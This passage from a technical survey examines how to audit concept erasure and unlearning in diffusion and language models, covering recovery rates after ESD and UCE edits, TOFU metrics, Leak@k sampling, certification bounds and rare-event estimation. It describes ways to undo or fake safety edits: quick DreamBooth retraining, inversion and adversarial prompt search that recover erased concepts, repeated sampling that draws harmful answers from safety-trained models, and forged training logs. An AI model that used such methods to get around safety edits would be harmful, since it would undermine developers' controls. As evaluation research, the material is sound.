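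| Recovery rate (%) | Unedited | After ESD | ESD, then reversed | ESD, then DreamBooth | After UCE | UCE, then reversed | UCE, then DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 77.0 | 4.8 | 74.5 | 40.5 | 25.0 | 76.0 | 78.5 |
| Parachute | 93.0 | 0.0 | 89.8 | 80.0 | 0.9 | 50.8 | 80.0 |
| Tench | 68.0 | 0.0 | 72.0 | 19.8 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 29.5 |
| Golf ball | 93.3 | 0.0 | 95.3 | 33.8 | 68.5 | 90.5 | 15.0 |
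| Average of ten objects | 74.9 | 0.5 | 76.7 | 47.0 | 11.2 | 48.8 | 58.3 |

Retraining took four to six minutes on one graphics card, so neither edit is much of a barrier to anyone who has the weights. This is true whatever the weights contained, because it concerns only what someone with the files can do quickly. It doesn't apply to a service that only lets users type prompts.

The study also concludes that the edits leave the concept's representations largely intact. That conclusion needs a negative control, but the study retrained only erased models. DreamBooth can teach a model a subject absent from its training data, such as a particular person's dog, in minutes. A model that had lost its representation of churches but could still represent buildings, towers and stained glass could probably learn churches about as fast.

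Some of the study's results suggest that the training supplied a good part of what came back. After ESD and then DreamBooth, similarity to Caravaggio's style reached 0.971, compared with 0.226 in the unedited model. For Van Gogh, it reached 0.492, compared with 0.189. Recovering something already in the weights shouldn't take a model to several times its original level. A low rate after retraining can simply mean that the training went badly. The UCE edit barely affected golf balls, leaving them at 68.5%, but DreamBooth lowered the rate to 15.0%. The study also timed the retraining on cassette players, which the classifier recognises in only 6.8% of the unedited model's pictures, so there was hardly a concept to bring back.

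The reversed training gives the most striking numbers, since it returned the ESD models almost exactly to the unedited model's rate for nearly every object. How much this shows depends on which model supplied the training target, which the description leaves unclear. The formula doesn't use the symbol for the erased weights, but the discussion refers to signals inside the erased models. If the unedited model supplied the target, as it does in ESD itself, the training copied churches back in from that model. That seems the likelier reading for the ESD models, because an ESD model's response to "church" points away from churches, and amplifying it would move the pictures further from them.

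*Erased or Dormant?* includes a formal proposition that a concept was not genuinely removed if a small change to the weights and prompt brings it back. The proposition leaves "small" undefined, and under a loose enough definition every image model would fail this test, including those that never learned the concept. Plotting recovery against training effort for both the edited model and a negative control would help.

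### Agreement and disagreement with the seed-likelihood test

Only ESD and UCE appear both in these studies and among the nine methods that Rusanovsky and colleagues tested with seed likelihood. The studies agree on both methods. Rusanovsky and colleagues conclude that information about the erased concept persists in the model, Lu and colleagues recover it with most of their probes, and a few minutes of training restore much of it. The agreement is meaningful because the probes fail in different ways. For example, inversion might itself introduce a picture of a church, but a probe that adds only noise can't.

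The tests disagree about how much the erasure methods differ. Lu and colleagues found that textual inversion recovered the concept from UCE models more than twice as often as from ESD-u models (71.2% against 31.8%). In the seed-likelihood test, the scores barely differed from the unedited model's, and every edited model reconstructed churches equally well. *M-ErasureBench* found just as little difference between methods when it used inversion on the erased model.

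The nine methods do not include gradient ascent or Task Vector, which would give the more informative comparison. If the seed-likelihood score for churches jumped after gradient ascent, that would be the first good sign that the score changes when a concept disappears. If it stayed near 2, it would be hard to keep treating the score as a measure of forgetting.

STEREO has at least a related result, which conflicts with the result from searched prompts. Text-free inversion with the length constraint recovered Van Gogh's style in 46% of pictures and churches in 78%, whereas textual inversion averaged 6.3% over the concepts it was tested on. STEREO may have stopped prompts from producing the pictures without removing the model's ability to generate them, which the 21.2% result on half-finished pictures mildly supports. Alternatively, text-free inversion may have supplied the churches itself.

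### What a recovered church proves, and what a failed search proves

A recovered church refutes a claim of removal only to the extent that the test didn't supply it. The noise probe and the ordinary DDPM sampler add only randomness, so the 16.9% for UCE refutes any claim that covers standard samplers. Textual inversion adds an encoding fitted to pictures of the concept, so a recovered church may come partly from the fitting. The summary of the published version also lists this limitation. Classifier guidance adds a network that can recognize churches. Inpainting supplies most of a church, and retraining can supply all of it.

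These differences would matter less with a suitable control. The gradient ascent models are a partial control. The classifier could recover the concept in only 3.7% of their pictures, so it can't produce churches from just any weights. But those models are also the most damaged, and nobody knows how an undamaged model that was never trained on churches would do on the same test.

These tests are safer for ranking removal methods than for refuting a claim that a concept was removed, because every method faces the same probe and the same outside help. Under every probe in the table, more of the concept can be recovered after UCE than after gradient ascent, and the probes alone are unlikely to explain this.

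A failed search supports much less, because it gives no bound on what another search might find. For example, excluding inpainting, no probe in the preprint recovered the concept from the Task Vector models in more than 11.0% of pictures. The published version added classifier guidance, which recovered the concept in 35.1% of pictures when combined with extra noise.

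## What do likelihood tests show when the model writes text?

Language models look like the easier case. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a question $q$ is the product

$$P(y\mid q)=\prod_{t=1}^{m}P(y_t\mid q,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}),$$

where $m$ is the number of tokens. One pass of the network over the finished text gives every factor. Nobody has to search for a seed, and the result is a probability, not a density. If a sentence has a probability of 0.14, you will get exactly that sentence about once in seven tries.

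The probability of a string depends on the decoding rule, which plays the same role for text as a sampler does for images. Plain sampling draws each token with the probability the network gives it. Top-p sampling first discards the least likely tokens, and a low temperature favours the more likely ones. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely next token, so one string has probability 1 and all others have 0.

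Greedy decoding can also miss a string that is more likely than its own output. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) describes a training passage with a 16.2% chance of being sampled, higher than the greedy output's. Greedy decoding never produced the passage because one of its tokens was only the second most likely at that position. Sampling would produce it after about six tries on average.

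### One fact has many wordings

Suppose a developer wants a language model to forget who painted *The Starry Night*. The concept is then the set $A$ of all answers that give the painter as Van Gogh, and its probability is a sum over strings:

$$P(A\mid q)=\sum_{y\in A}P(y\mid q).$$

If each of 1,000 wordings of a fact has a probability of 0.0001, their combined probability is 10%. An auditor who scored only one wording would find an NLL of 9.2 and might conclude that the model had forgotten the fact, even though one user in ten would still get the right answer. As with the images of churches, the total probability is a sum over many individually unlikely outputs.

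The problem is older than research on removal. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) described how strings such as "computer" and "PC" compete for the same probability, so a correct answer can score badly because some of the probability goes to its synonyms. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that a test can then mark a model wrong even though the model gives the correct concept more total probability than any other.

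One remedy is to score several paraphrases and keep the highest score. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) recommends this for multiple-choice tests because one reasonable wording with a high probability is enough to show knowledge. The highest score is a sensible way to find out whether a model knows something, but it is the wrong statistic for showing that it doesn't, since even the best wording in the example above scores only 0.0001.

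Counting other wordings can more than double the estimated chance that a model reproduces memorised text. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, gave a 13-billion-parameter Llama model the start of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. The exact continuation had a probability of 0.1431. Two slightly different continuations had probabilities of 0.1477 and 0.0671, so the chance of getting the passage nearly word for word was at least 0.3579. For some other passages, the exact text had zero probability and the near copies had a combined probability of more than 0.85.

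They could not compute the full sum. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has more than $10^{12}$ variants that differ in at most two tokens, and it is much harder to define which texts state a fact than which are close to a passage. Their method follows the most probable continuations and adds up the probabilities of those that end close to the target. This gives a guaranteed lower limit on the sum and takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples. The limit can refute a claim of removal but can't support one, because the full sum may be larger.

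### Answer probability, truth ratio and forget quality

Unlearning is the usual name for removing knowledge from a language model. Many researchers test it with *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 fictional authors. A language model first learns all the pairs through fine-tuning (a short round of further training). The edit must then remove its knowledge of 2, 10 or 20 of the authors, who make up the forget set.

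The simplest measure is the probability of the correct answer, $P(a\mid q)^{1/|a|}$, where $|a|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. The exponent makes long and short answers comparable, but it also makes large changes in probability look small. A 20-token answer with a probability of 0.0001 scores 0.63. If an edit makes that answer a thousand times less likely, the score falls only to 0.45.

The truth ratio compares wrong answers with a right one:

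$$R=\frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}P(\hat a_i\mid q)^{1/|\hat a_i|}}{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}} .$$

Here $\tilde a$ is a paraphrase of the correct answer, and the $\hat a_i$ are five false answers built on the same template. For one invented novelist, the paraphrase gives her genre as historical fiction, and one false answer gives it as romance. Maini and colleagues use a paraphrase because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording the model trained on. A low ratio means the model still favours the correct answer over the false ones.

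Forget quality compares the unlearned model's ratios with those of a negative control, a model fine-tuned on all the authors except those in the forget set. It computes $R$ for every forget-set question under both models and applies a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions and converts it to a p-value. Comparing models trained on the same data gave a p-value of 0.90, while comparing a model trained on the forget set with one that wasn't gave about $2\times10^{-19}$.

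Without such a control, no fixed probability shows that a model lacks a concept. A model that was never trained on an author's work can still guess facts about the author, and how well it guesses varies from one training run to the next. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, asked three such models, differing only in random seed, about the profession of an invented author's father. The answer "a professional videographer" had NLLs of 1.2, 2.8 and 6.4, so one model gave it about 180 times the probability that another did.

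The control takes little compute in TOFU because its author profiles are fictional and enter the model through one short fine-tuning run. Real knowledge is spread through the original training data, so leaving it out means retraining from scratch. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, calls this computationally infeasible for modern language models and says that evaluations use proxies instead.

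Forget quality also treats a high p-value as success, although it only means that the test found no difference. With the smallest forget set, which has 40 questions, the two cumulative distributions can be up to about 30 percentage points apart without the p-value dropping below 0.05. With 400 questions the limit is about 10 points. This leniency didn't matter in the original experiments, because none of the four baseline methods reached 0.05 on the smallest set. On the larger sets, the models that scored well had become unusable, and some wrote gibberish.

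Forget quality also depends on how the test answers are worded. Cho and colleagues used gradient ascent to remove the smallest forget set from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On a log scale where 0 is perfect, forget quality rose from −20.73 to −5.03, but the model still reproduced some of the forgotten answers word for word. When they replaced the paraphrased answers in the test with the originals, the score was −31.05. That number looks wrong, since an exact test on 40 questions per model can't go below about −22.7, but the copied answers leave little doubt that the original wording lowers the score. The model clearly fails TOFU's own threshold even at −5.03, but the apparent improvement from −20.73 is misleading.

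A very low probability can also come from general damage to the model. For the question about the father's profession, a model edited with gradient ascent on the largest forget set gave "a professional videographer" an NLL of 1,856, a probability of about $10^{-806}$. It gave similar NLLs to dermatologist, accountant and every other plausible guess, and when asked the question, it repeated the word "narratives".

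### Judging the whole output distribution

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, sampled answers from the model instead of using fixed ones. For each question, they drew $n$ answers, scored each for leaked information, and used the scores to bound leakage in the next answer. They usually set $n=1{,}024$ and allowed a 1% chance that a bound was wrong.

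If an answer either leaks or doesn't, the bound is the standard Clopper–Pearson upper limit on a rate. When none of the 1,024 answers leaks, it comes to 0.45%. For a score between 0 and 1, such as the share of the reference answer's words that reappear, they bound the chance of exceeding any level $x$:

$$\Pr(X>x)\;\le\;1-F_n(x)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}},$$

where $F_n(x)$ is the share of sampled answers that scored at most $x$ and $\alpha$ is the 1%. The last term is 0.047 at these settings, so this bound can't fall below 4.7% even if every answer is clean. Two further bounds cover the average score and its standard deviation.

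They tried the first bound on a Llama 2 model that other researchers had edited to forget Harry Potter, counting an answer as a leak if it contained the relevant keyword. Under greedy decoding, the knowledge appeared to be gone. Under sampling, the upper bound on the leak rate exceeded 10% for 38% of the questions. With 1,024 answers per question, the bound gets that high only if about 80 answers leak, so the measured leak rate on those questions was at least about 8%. The experiment had no control model that had never been trained on the books, and some of the keywords may have been easy to guess.

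In a plot of 1,024 sampled answers to a single TOFU question, methods with identical scores under greedy decoding had quite different score distributions, and some still revealed much of the answer in part of their samples. The scores were ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with the reference answer. This is a rough measure for TOFU because a false answer can repeat most of a true sentence.

The bounds cover only fixed questions, as Scholten and colleagues acknowledge. The bounds also hold only for the decoding rule used, here top-p sampling that kept the most likely tokens up to 90% of the probability.

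Their remedy was to train the model to be more certain when it answers forget-set questions, so that its samples vary less. This lowers the risk only if the model settles on a wrong answer.

### Repeated sampling, and what a model can guess

A user who gets a wrong answer can ask again. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure the expected score of the most revealing answer among $k$ samples. They drew 200 answers to each question about TOFU's largest forget set, from edited versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. A second model judged whether an answer implied the correct one, which takes care of the many wordings, at least as far as the judge is reliable. These are the shares of questions that leaked, with plain sampling:

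| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
| Retrained without the authors | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% |
| NPO with Scholten and colleagues' certainty training | 24.6% | 51.4% | 76.4% |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 30.7% | 55.2% |
| LoUK | 4.9% | 20.4% | 60.2% |
| RULE, their own method | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4.1% |

NPO (negative preference optimisation) is a gentler relative of gradient ascent, and BLUR-NPO builds on it. LoUK is another recent unlearning method.

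Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting. But the retrained model (second row), which never saw these authors, still "leaked" on 62.2% of the questions within 128 tries, because many answers are guessable. If each try had a 16.9% chance on every question, 128 tries would have found practically every answer, so the correct guesses must be concentrated on the easy questions.

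Compared with this control, NPO left some knowledge in the model. It closed 69% of the gap between the unedited and the retrained model with one answer per question, but only 53% with 128 answers, so repeated sampling exposed knowledge that a single sample mostly missed. Models edited with BLUR-NPO and LoUK leaked less than the retrained model at every number of tries, so their averages are no evidence that they retained any of the knowledge.

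An average can hide differences between questions, though, because an edited model might suppress the easy guesses and still reveal facts that no one could guess. One question asked what field an invented author's books focus on, and the correct answer was leadership. The most revealing of 128 answers from the retrained model said psychology, while BLUR-NPO's most revealing answer said leadership. Comparing the two models question by question would show how common this is.

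In the opposite case, the task was to forget a news story about a Polish bus route to Hel whose number changed from 666 to 669. The edited models produced 669 within 64 samples, and so did the model retrained without the story. A test that counted recovered answers would have classified all of these models as remembering the story.

RULE repeatedly samples the model's own answers, adds the ones that leak to the forget set and continues the edit. Its rate of 4.1% is far below that of a model that never knew the authors, so the edited model has learned to avoid even lucky guesses. That may suit a developer who wants silence, but a model without the knowledge would sometimes guess correctly. RULE trained on the same questions used in the test, so its score is weak evidence of how the model handles rephrased ones.

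Leakage depended heavily on the decoding rule. When top-p sampling kept only the most likely tokens making up 20% of the probability, leakage on TOFU hardly rose with more tries, even at a high temperature. A developer could truthfully report almost no leakage with that setting, but someone who downloaded the weights could change it.

### Low probabilities alongside recoverable knowledge

A model may have memorised a passage even if it gives that passage a tiny probability. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, compare the probability of a passage the model may have trained on with those of similar passages it can't have seen. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 50-token passages from books, the probability had to exceed a threshold between $10^{-27}$ and $10^{-21}$, depending on the book, to support a claim of memorisation. Even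 $10^{-27}$ over 50 tokens is an average of 0.29 per token. Some memorised passages are therefore too improbable for anyone to sample. A probability below the threshold isn't evidence that the model forgot the passage.

Comparing results on training passages with results on newer passages also guards against mistaking guesses for memorisation. OLMo 2, whose training data is public, correctly completed 7.54% of Wikipedia passages from that data under greedy decoding when the missing part was 10 tokens long. The rate for newer passages implied that guessing could account for 1.84 percentage points, about a quarter of the apparent memorisation.

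The wording of a question can also change a likelihood score. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) compared types of English paraphrase after an edit with SimNPO, a simplified NPO. Questions rephrased with a modal verb (such as "can" or "might") gave the correct answer a higher likelihood than other phrasings of the same question in 67.6% of comparisons. Before the edit, the figure was already 77.7%. These figures compare phrasings and don't measure how much knowledge was left, but they show that an audit with only one phrasing can easily pick one that gives the correct answer a lower likelihood than another would.

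Other researchers look inside the network. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) reports that existing methods suppress the sensitive output, but the knowledge remains in the hidden representations, the network's internal activity. Evidence of this kind also needs a control. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that some tests put substantial new information into the model and may re-teach it what they are testing for. They conclude that current evaluations can overstate or understate success.

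### Which limits carry over from images

Most of the problems with seeds in image models don't arise with text. An auditor doesn't need inversion, a typical set or a volume term. Strings are discrete, so stretching the coordinates can't change their probabilities, and the argument against comparing image densities doesn't apply. Different token sequences can spell the same text, much as several seeds can produce the same picture, but the extra sequences usually add little to the text's probability.

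Searching for a prompt has the same problem as inversion, however. It can make a model output text that was not in its training data, just as inversion can make a face generator reconstruct a car. Some researchers search for a prompt that makes a model output a chosen sentence, and treat success as a sign of memorisation. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues used this method to get a 2023 Llama model to reproduce a famous hockey quotation, but it also worked for a remark that a basketball player made in 2026.

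The comparison with a retrained model carries over in the other direction, from text to images. Cho and colleagues draw outputs from both models and measure how much less likely each model finds the other's outputs. The sum of the two average differences in log likelihood, which they call FADE, is zero if the models behave identically. For images they estimate it from denoising losses, assuming that the loss is an equally loose bound for both models, which is doubtful after an edit. They tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.5, fine-tuned on a collection of pictures in 50 styles:

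| Model | Van Gogh prompts that gave no Van Gogh style | FADE |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0% | 108.2 |
| Retrained without the style | 99% | 1.9 |
| ESD | 100% | 209.4 |
| EraseDiff | 98% | 327.8 |
| SalUn | 26% | 216.9 |
| Scissorhands | 88% | 149.2 |

ESD is so far from the retrained models because it drew pictures with hardly any style when asked for Van Gogh, while they drew a consistent but wrong style. But ESD, which never produced Van Gogh's style, has almost the same FADE as SalUn, which still produced it three times in four. The unedited model, which always produced it, scores better than either. FADE measures how far a model is from one that never learned the style, and this distance can be large whether the concept is present or absent. The retrained models are also an imperfect control. Stable Diffusion 1.5 had seen many Van Gogh paintings before fine-tuning, so they lacked only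 this collection's version of his style.

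## What kind of evidence could support a certificate?

The most direct evidence for a certificate is a large random sample of the model's own outputs. The calculation that turned 1,500 clean images into a limit of 0.2% works for any number $n$ of independent pictures. If none of them shows the concept, the 95% upper bound on its probability $p$ is

$$p_{95} = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If none of fifty generated pictures shows a church, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of churches is 5.8%. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million pictures with no churches. At two seconds a picture, that is roughly 1,700 GPU-hours, about 1% of the figure Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues give for retraining Stable Diffusion 2.0. A single church in a sample of $n$ pictures still allows a certificate, but raises the bound from about $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$.

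### Conditions on the zero-hit bound

The formula requires each sample to be a fresh draw of everything the certificate covers, including the prompt. Suppose a tester makes three million pictures from 600 random prompts, with 5,000 seeds each. For finding bad prompts, these count as only 600 samples. If one prompt in 200 always brought churches back, the tester would still miss all such prompts about 5% of the time.

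The tester also has to fix $n$ in advance and test once. A model that draws churches at a rate of $3/n$ passes 5% of the time. A developer who reruns the test with new seeds after every failure has about an even chance of passing within 14 attempts.

If a classifier recognises only a share $s$ of the churches, it finds them at a rate of $sp$, and the bound on $p$ becomes $3/(sn)$. The tester also has to estimate $s$. If the classifier recognises 90 out of 100 church pictures, splitting the 5% error evenly between the two estimates gives a lower limit of 82% for $s$ and an upper limit of $3.7/n$ for $sp$, so the bound on $p$ is about $4.5/n$.

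This correction works only if the 100 pictures resemble the churches that the erased model would make. If the edit left only cartoon and stained-glass churches, and the classifier was trained on photographs, $s$ could be close to zero, and then no number of clean pictures would help. False alarms do less harm because people can check the flagged pictures by eye. A classifier that wrongly flags one picture in 1,000 would flag 3,000 out of three million.

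Mansi and colleagues add the detector's error to the bound instead of dividing by $s$, and the resulting bound is loose. When they tested an unedited model on a category of violent images, the classifier found the concept in 15.8% of pictures, but the certified bound was 73.7%. Two classifiers' error rates added 27.1 points to the bound. Another 26.8 points came from failed attempts to produce a valid test prompt, which the method counts as leaks, and 4 points were sampling margin. If those terms stayed the same after an edit, a model that never produced the concept would still get a bound of 57.9%.

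Their sampling margin is also wider than necessary for a rare concept, because it comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which gives the same margin whatever the rate. With 12,270 pictures and a 0.4% chance of error, the margin is 1.5 percentage points. If none of those pictures showed the concept, the exact zero-hit formula would give 0.045 percentage points, 33 times tighter.

For artistic styles, the average certified bounds for edited models ranged from 5.1% to 63.7%. In 4 of 36 comparisons, an adversarial prompt search recovered styles at a rate above the certified upper bound. For one method and model, the search recovered styles 50.2% of the time against a bound of 42.7%. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the bound covers only prompt encodings along one direction that a trained probe picked out. The prompts the search found hardly made sense as text and probably had encodings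 that didn't lie along that direction.

The same limit applies to every sampling certificate. Such a certificate holds only for the stated prompts, seed distribution and sampler. Switching to another standard sampler made the UCE model generate far more of the erased concepts.

### Importance sampling over seeds

Seed likelihood has a legitimate use here, as a correction factor. Direct sampling wastes nearly all its pictures when the concept is rare. Importance sampling draws seeds from a different distribution $q$, called the proposal, that yields churches more often, and then weights each church to undo the favouritism:

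$$\hat P=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\big[G_\theta(z_i,c)\in A\big]\,w(z_i),\qquad w(z)=\frac{\mathcal N(z;0,I)}{q(z)} .$$

If $q$ makes a seed 1,000 times as likely as the standard Gaussian does, an image of a church generated from that seed counts as 1/1,000 of a hit. The tester can compute both densities exactly, without inversion or a volume term.

If the concept is every output above 4 in the earlier model whose output is $|z|$, its preimage is every seed above 4 or below −4. Each side has a probability of 0.0032%, so the concept probability is 0.0063%. Measuring one side to within 10% by sampling seeds directly takes about 3.2 million seeds. If the tester instead draws from a Gaussian centred on 4, about half the draws land above 4, each with weight $e^{8-4z}$, and 450 draws give the same precision.

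But those 450 draws give 0.0032%, half the true value, because the proposal produces a seed below −4 only about once in $10^{15}$ draws. The method is still unbiased in theory, since such a draw would have a weight of at least 26 billion, enough to correct the average, but in practice no tester will ever see one. The 450 weights also look normal, so the tester reports the wrong estimate with a 10% error bar.

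*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) uses the term "under-covers" for a proposal that gives part of the event too little probability compared with the base model. Textbook conditions allow this because they require only that the proposal can produce every seed the original distribution can produce. For example, a Gaussian centred on 4 can still produce −4.

The problem is much worse for image models, because nobody has mapped the preimage. Suppose an auditor built a proposal from the 1,000 garbage-truck seeds that Rusanovsky and colleagues collected, and sampled only near them. Ordinary seeds almost never fall there, so the estimate would be practically zero for any model, including the unedited one, which generates garbage trucks when prompted.

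High dimensions also make the weights unstable. A weight is a product of 16,384 factors, one for each number in the seed, so small differences compound. If the proposal shrinks every number by 1%, about 29 weighted draws carry as much information as one ordinary draw. At 2% it takes about a million, and at 5% more than $10^{41}$. A proposal that changes only the directions that matter for churches avoids this, as in the $|z|$ example, but someone first has to find those directions.

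One safeguard is to mix the two distributions. If the tester draws 10% of the seeds from the standard Gaussian, no weight can exceed 10. However, only those Gaussian seeds can land in a part of the preimage that the proposal misses. If none of $n$ total draws lands there, the bound on its probability is $30/n$, ten times the bound from direct sampling with the same $n$. To certify a probability below one in a million, the tester would still need three million Gaussian seeds.

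Importance sampling is better at refuting a certificate than at supporting one. The weights are never negative and the estimate is right on average, so it exceeds 20 times the true probability at most 5% of the time. A twentieth of the estimate is a valid 95% lower bound, however poor the proposal. For example, an estimate of 1 in 1,000 would put the concept probability above 1 in 20,000 with 95% confidence, refuting a claim that it is at most one in a million. An upper bound requires proof that the proposal covers the whole preimage, and nobody seems to have such a proof for an image generator.

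### Steering the picture as it forms

A tester can also start from ordinary seeds and steer the image towards the concept during sampling. *Towards accurate extreme event likelihoods from diffusion model climate emulators* describes this method for tropical cyclones in a climate model. The method computes the density of each steered image with and without the steering, and uses the ratio as the image's weight. This gave a lower standard error than direct sampling.

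Here the weights depend on image density, which includes an estimated volume term, and errors in a log density don't average out after exponentiation. If the log weight has a random error with a standard deviation of 2, the average weight is about $e^2$, or 7.4, times too high. The team averaged each divergence estimate over three random vectors to reduce this noise.

*Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* avoids densities altogether. The method needs a sampler that adds noise at each step, and it adds a push along the gradient of a score $r$ that rises as the picture approaches the rare event. After each step from $x_k$ to $x_{k-1}$, the log weight changes by

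$$r_{k-1}(x_{k-1})-r_k(x_k)-\tfrac12\zeta_k^2\lVert\nabla r_k(x_k)\rVert^2-\zeta_k\,\nabla r_k(x_k)^{\top}\epsilon_k ,$$

where $\epsilon_k$ is the noise the sampler added and $\zeta_k$ is a constant of the sampler. The tester already has all of these. The method runs many pictures at once, and when a few of them hold most of the weight, it copies those and drops the rest.

For events with probabilities between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, such as hot and dry extremes in a climate model, this method was 9 to 1,413 times as efficient as direct sampling. The estimate is provably right on average for any choice of $r$, but it varies widely if $r$ is chosen poorly. For churches, $r$ would probably come from a classifier. If the classifier pushed every picture towards stone churches with steeples, wooden chapels would be as hard to find as the seeds below −4.

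### Rare-event estimates checked against known answers

The clearest tests of such estimators use small language models, for which researchers had enough compute to measure the true probabilities. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested estimates of how often a random input makes a transformer with one, two or four layers choose a particular next token. They chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and 1 in 100,000, and got the true values from about 4.3 billion random inputs each. The estimators were limited to 65,536 runs of the model, too few for direct sampling to find most of these events even once.

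Wu and Hilton compared importance sampling with extrapolation from the network's internal activity. Their main extrapolation method splits each activity pattern into two parts, treats the parts as independent, and recombines them into billions of artificial cases. Both beat direct sampling, and importance sampling did best. But importance sampling has to find actual inputs that trigger the token, and they note that it probably won't give a positive estimate if the search finds none.

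Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same benchmark and found that importance-sampling estimates often collapsed to zero for the rarest tokens. Such a zero can be mistaken for a clean result, but the $3/n$ rule doesn't apply to it, because finding no hits in samples from a proposal bounds the event's probability under the proposal, not under the model's normal inputs.

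The extrapolation method avoided estimates of zero but overestimated, especially for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu's method, which moves samples through the network's activity space in stages, was closer to the truth on average, but its estimates varied more. It also gave some severe underestimates, which they traced to a poor assumption about how activity is distributed. An auditor would prefer overestimates to underestimates, but a method that usually overestimates doesn't provide an upper bound.

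Estimators have also worked on full-size models and whole answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered the internal activity of five safety-trained models so that they gave harmful answers more often, sampled from the altered versions, and reweighted the answers. The estimates matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The direct counts show why such estimates are needed. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 test questions under greedy decoding, but to 74.0% at least once in 10,000 samples. The researchers checked their estimates against those same 10,000 samples, so agreement can't validate an estimate far below 1 in 10,000.

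Another option is to extrapolate from the worst cases in a test to the worst cases in deployment. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) does this for behaviours that never appeared in the evaluation. It also reports that the forecasts depend heavily on the assumed shape of the tail, the distribution of rare extremes. Assuming a log-normal tail led to moderate underestimates of the extremes and, as a result, severe underestimates of how often the behaviour would occur.

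### What certified data removal guarantees

Certified data removal gives a guarantee without sampling outputs. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, define it by comparison with retraining. Let $L$ be a training procedure with some randomness in it, $D$ the training data, and $x$ the example to remove. A removal procedure $M$ takes the trained model and produces a new one. It is certified if, for every set of models $T$, every dataset and every example,

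$$e^{-\epsilon}\;\le\;\frac{\Pr\big[M(L(D),D,x)\in T\big]}{\Pr\big[L(D\setminus x)\in T\big]}\;\le\;e^{\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. The denominator describes the models you could get by running the same training procedure on the same data without $x$. With $\epsilon=0.1$, anything that happens with a 1% chance after retraining happens with a chance between 0.90% and 1.11% after removal. No test of the model can then tell reliably whether the developer removed $x$ or never used it.

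Showing that the weights are close to those of a retrained model isn't enough for a certificate. Guo and colleagues give the example of a linear model in which one weight is exactly zero unless a certain example was in the training data. If a removal procedure leaves that weight tiny but nonzero, anyone who inspects it can tell that the example was there.

The removal procedure corrects the weights with one Newton step, which uses the curvature of the loss to estimate where training would have ended without the removed example $x$. The remaining error shrinks as the dataset grows, and the developer hides it by adding a random linear term to the loss during the original training.

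The proofs cover linear models with a convex, differentiable loss and a penalty on large weights, which together guarantee a single best solution. The error bound grows in proportion to the number of examples removed in sequence. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) relaxes the definition by requiring the guarantee to hold only on a high-probability set of datasets. Stable Diffusion meets neither main condition of the original theorem, because its loss isn't convex and its developers didn't add the random term when they trained it.

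### Removing the pictures and removing the concept

Even a perfect data-removal certificate would bound the probability of the concept only relative to a model retrained without the removed data. Averaged over the randomness of training, the edited model could draw churches at most $e^{\epsilon}$ times as often as a retrained one. If the retrained models drew a recognisable church 30% of the time, the edited model could do the same and still satisfy the certificate.

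A model trained without church photographs could easily still learn to draw churches. It would have seen castles with towers, town halls with clocks, and museums with stained glass, and might combine them into a church when asked for a stone building with a steeple and tall arched windows. The data would also still contain some churches in the background of street scenes and landscapes whose captions don't mention them. Van Gogh's style may be even harder to remove this way, because many other painters used thick, visible brushstrokes. Filtering the data has already failed to remove a concept in practice, since CommonCanvas draws Mickey Mouse.

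A low concept probability also does not imply that the concept's training data has stopped influencing the model. A developer could cut the probability to nearly zero by blocking every output that a classifier recognises as a church, while every church photograph in the training data kept its influence on the weights.

### Why inspecting the weights can't prove unlearning

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that even someone with a model's full weights can't tell from them whether data was removed, because different datasets can lead to the same weights.

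Each update in neural network training uses only the average gradient over a small batch of examples. Suppose a developer must remove one photograph. For each update that used it, the developer can look for a batch without the photograph that has nearly the same average gradient. Replacing the batches in the training log gives a record of training that never used the photograph and ends at the same weights. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. They prove that such replacements exist for the usual form of training under realistic assumptions, and they carried out forging on standard models and datasets.

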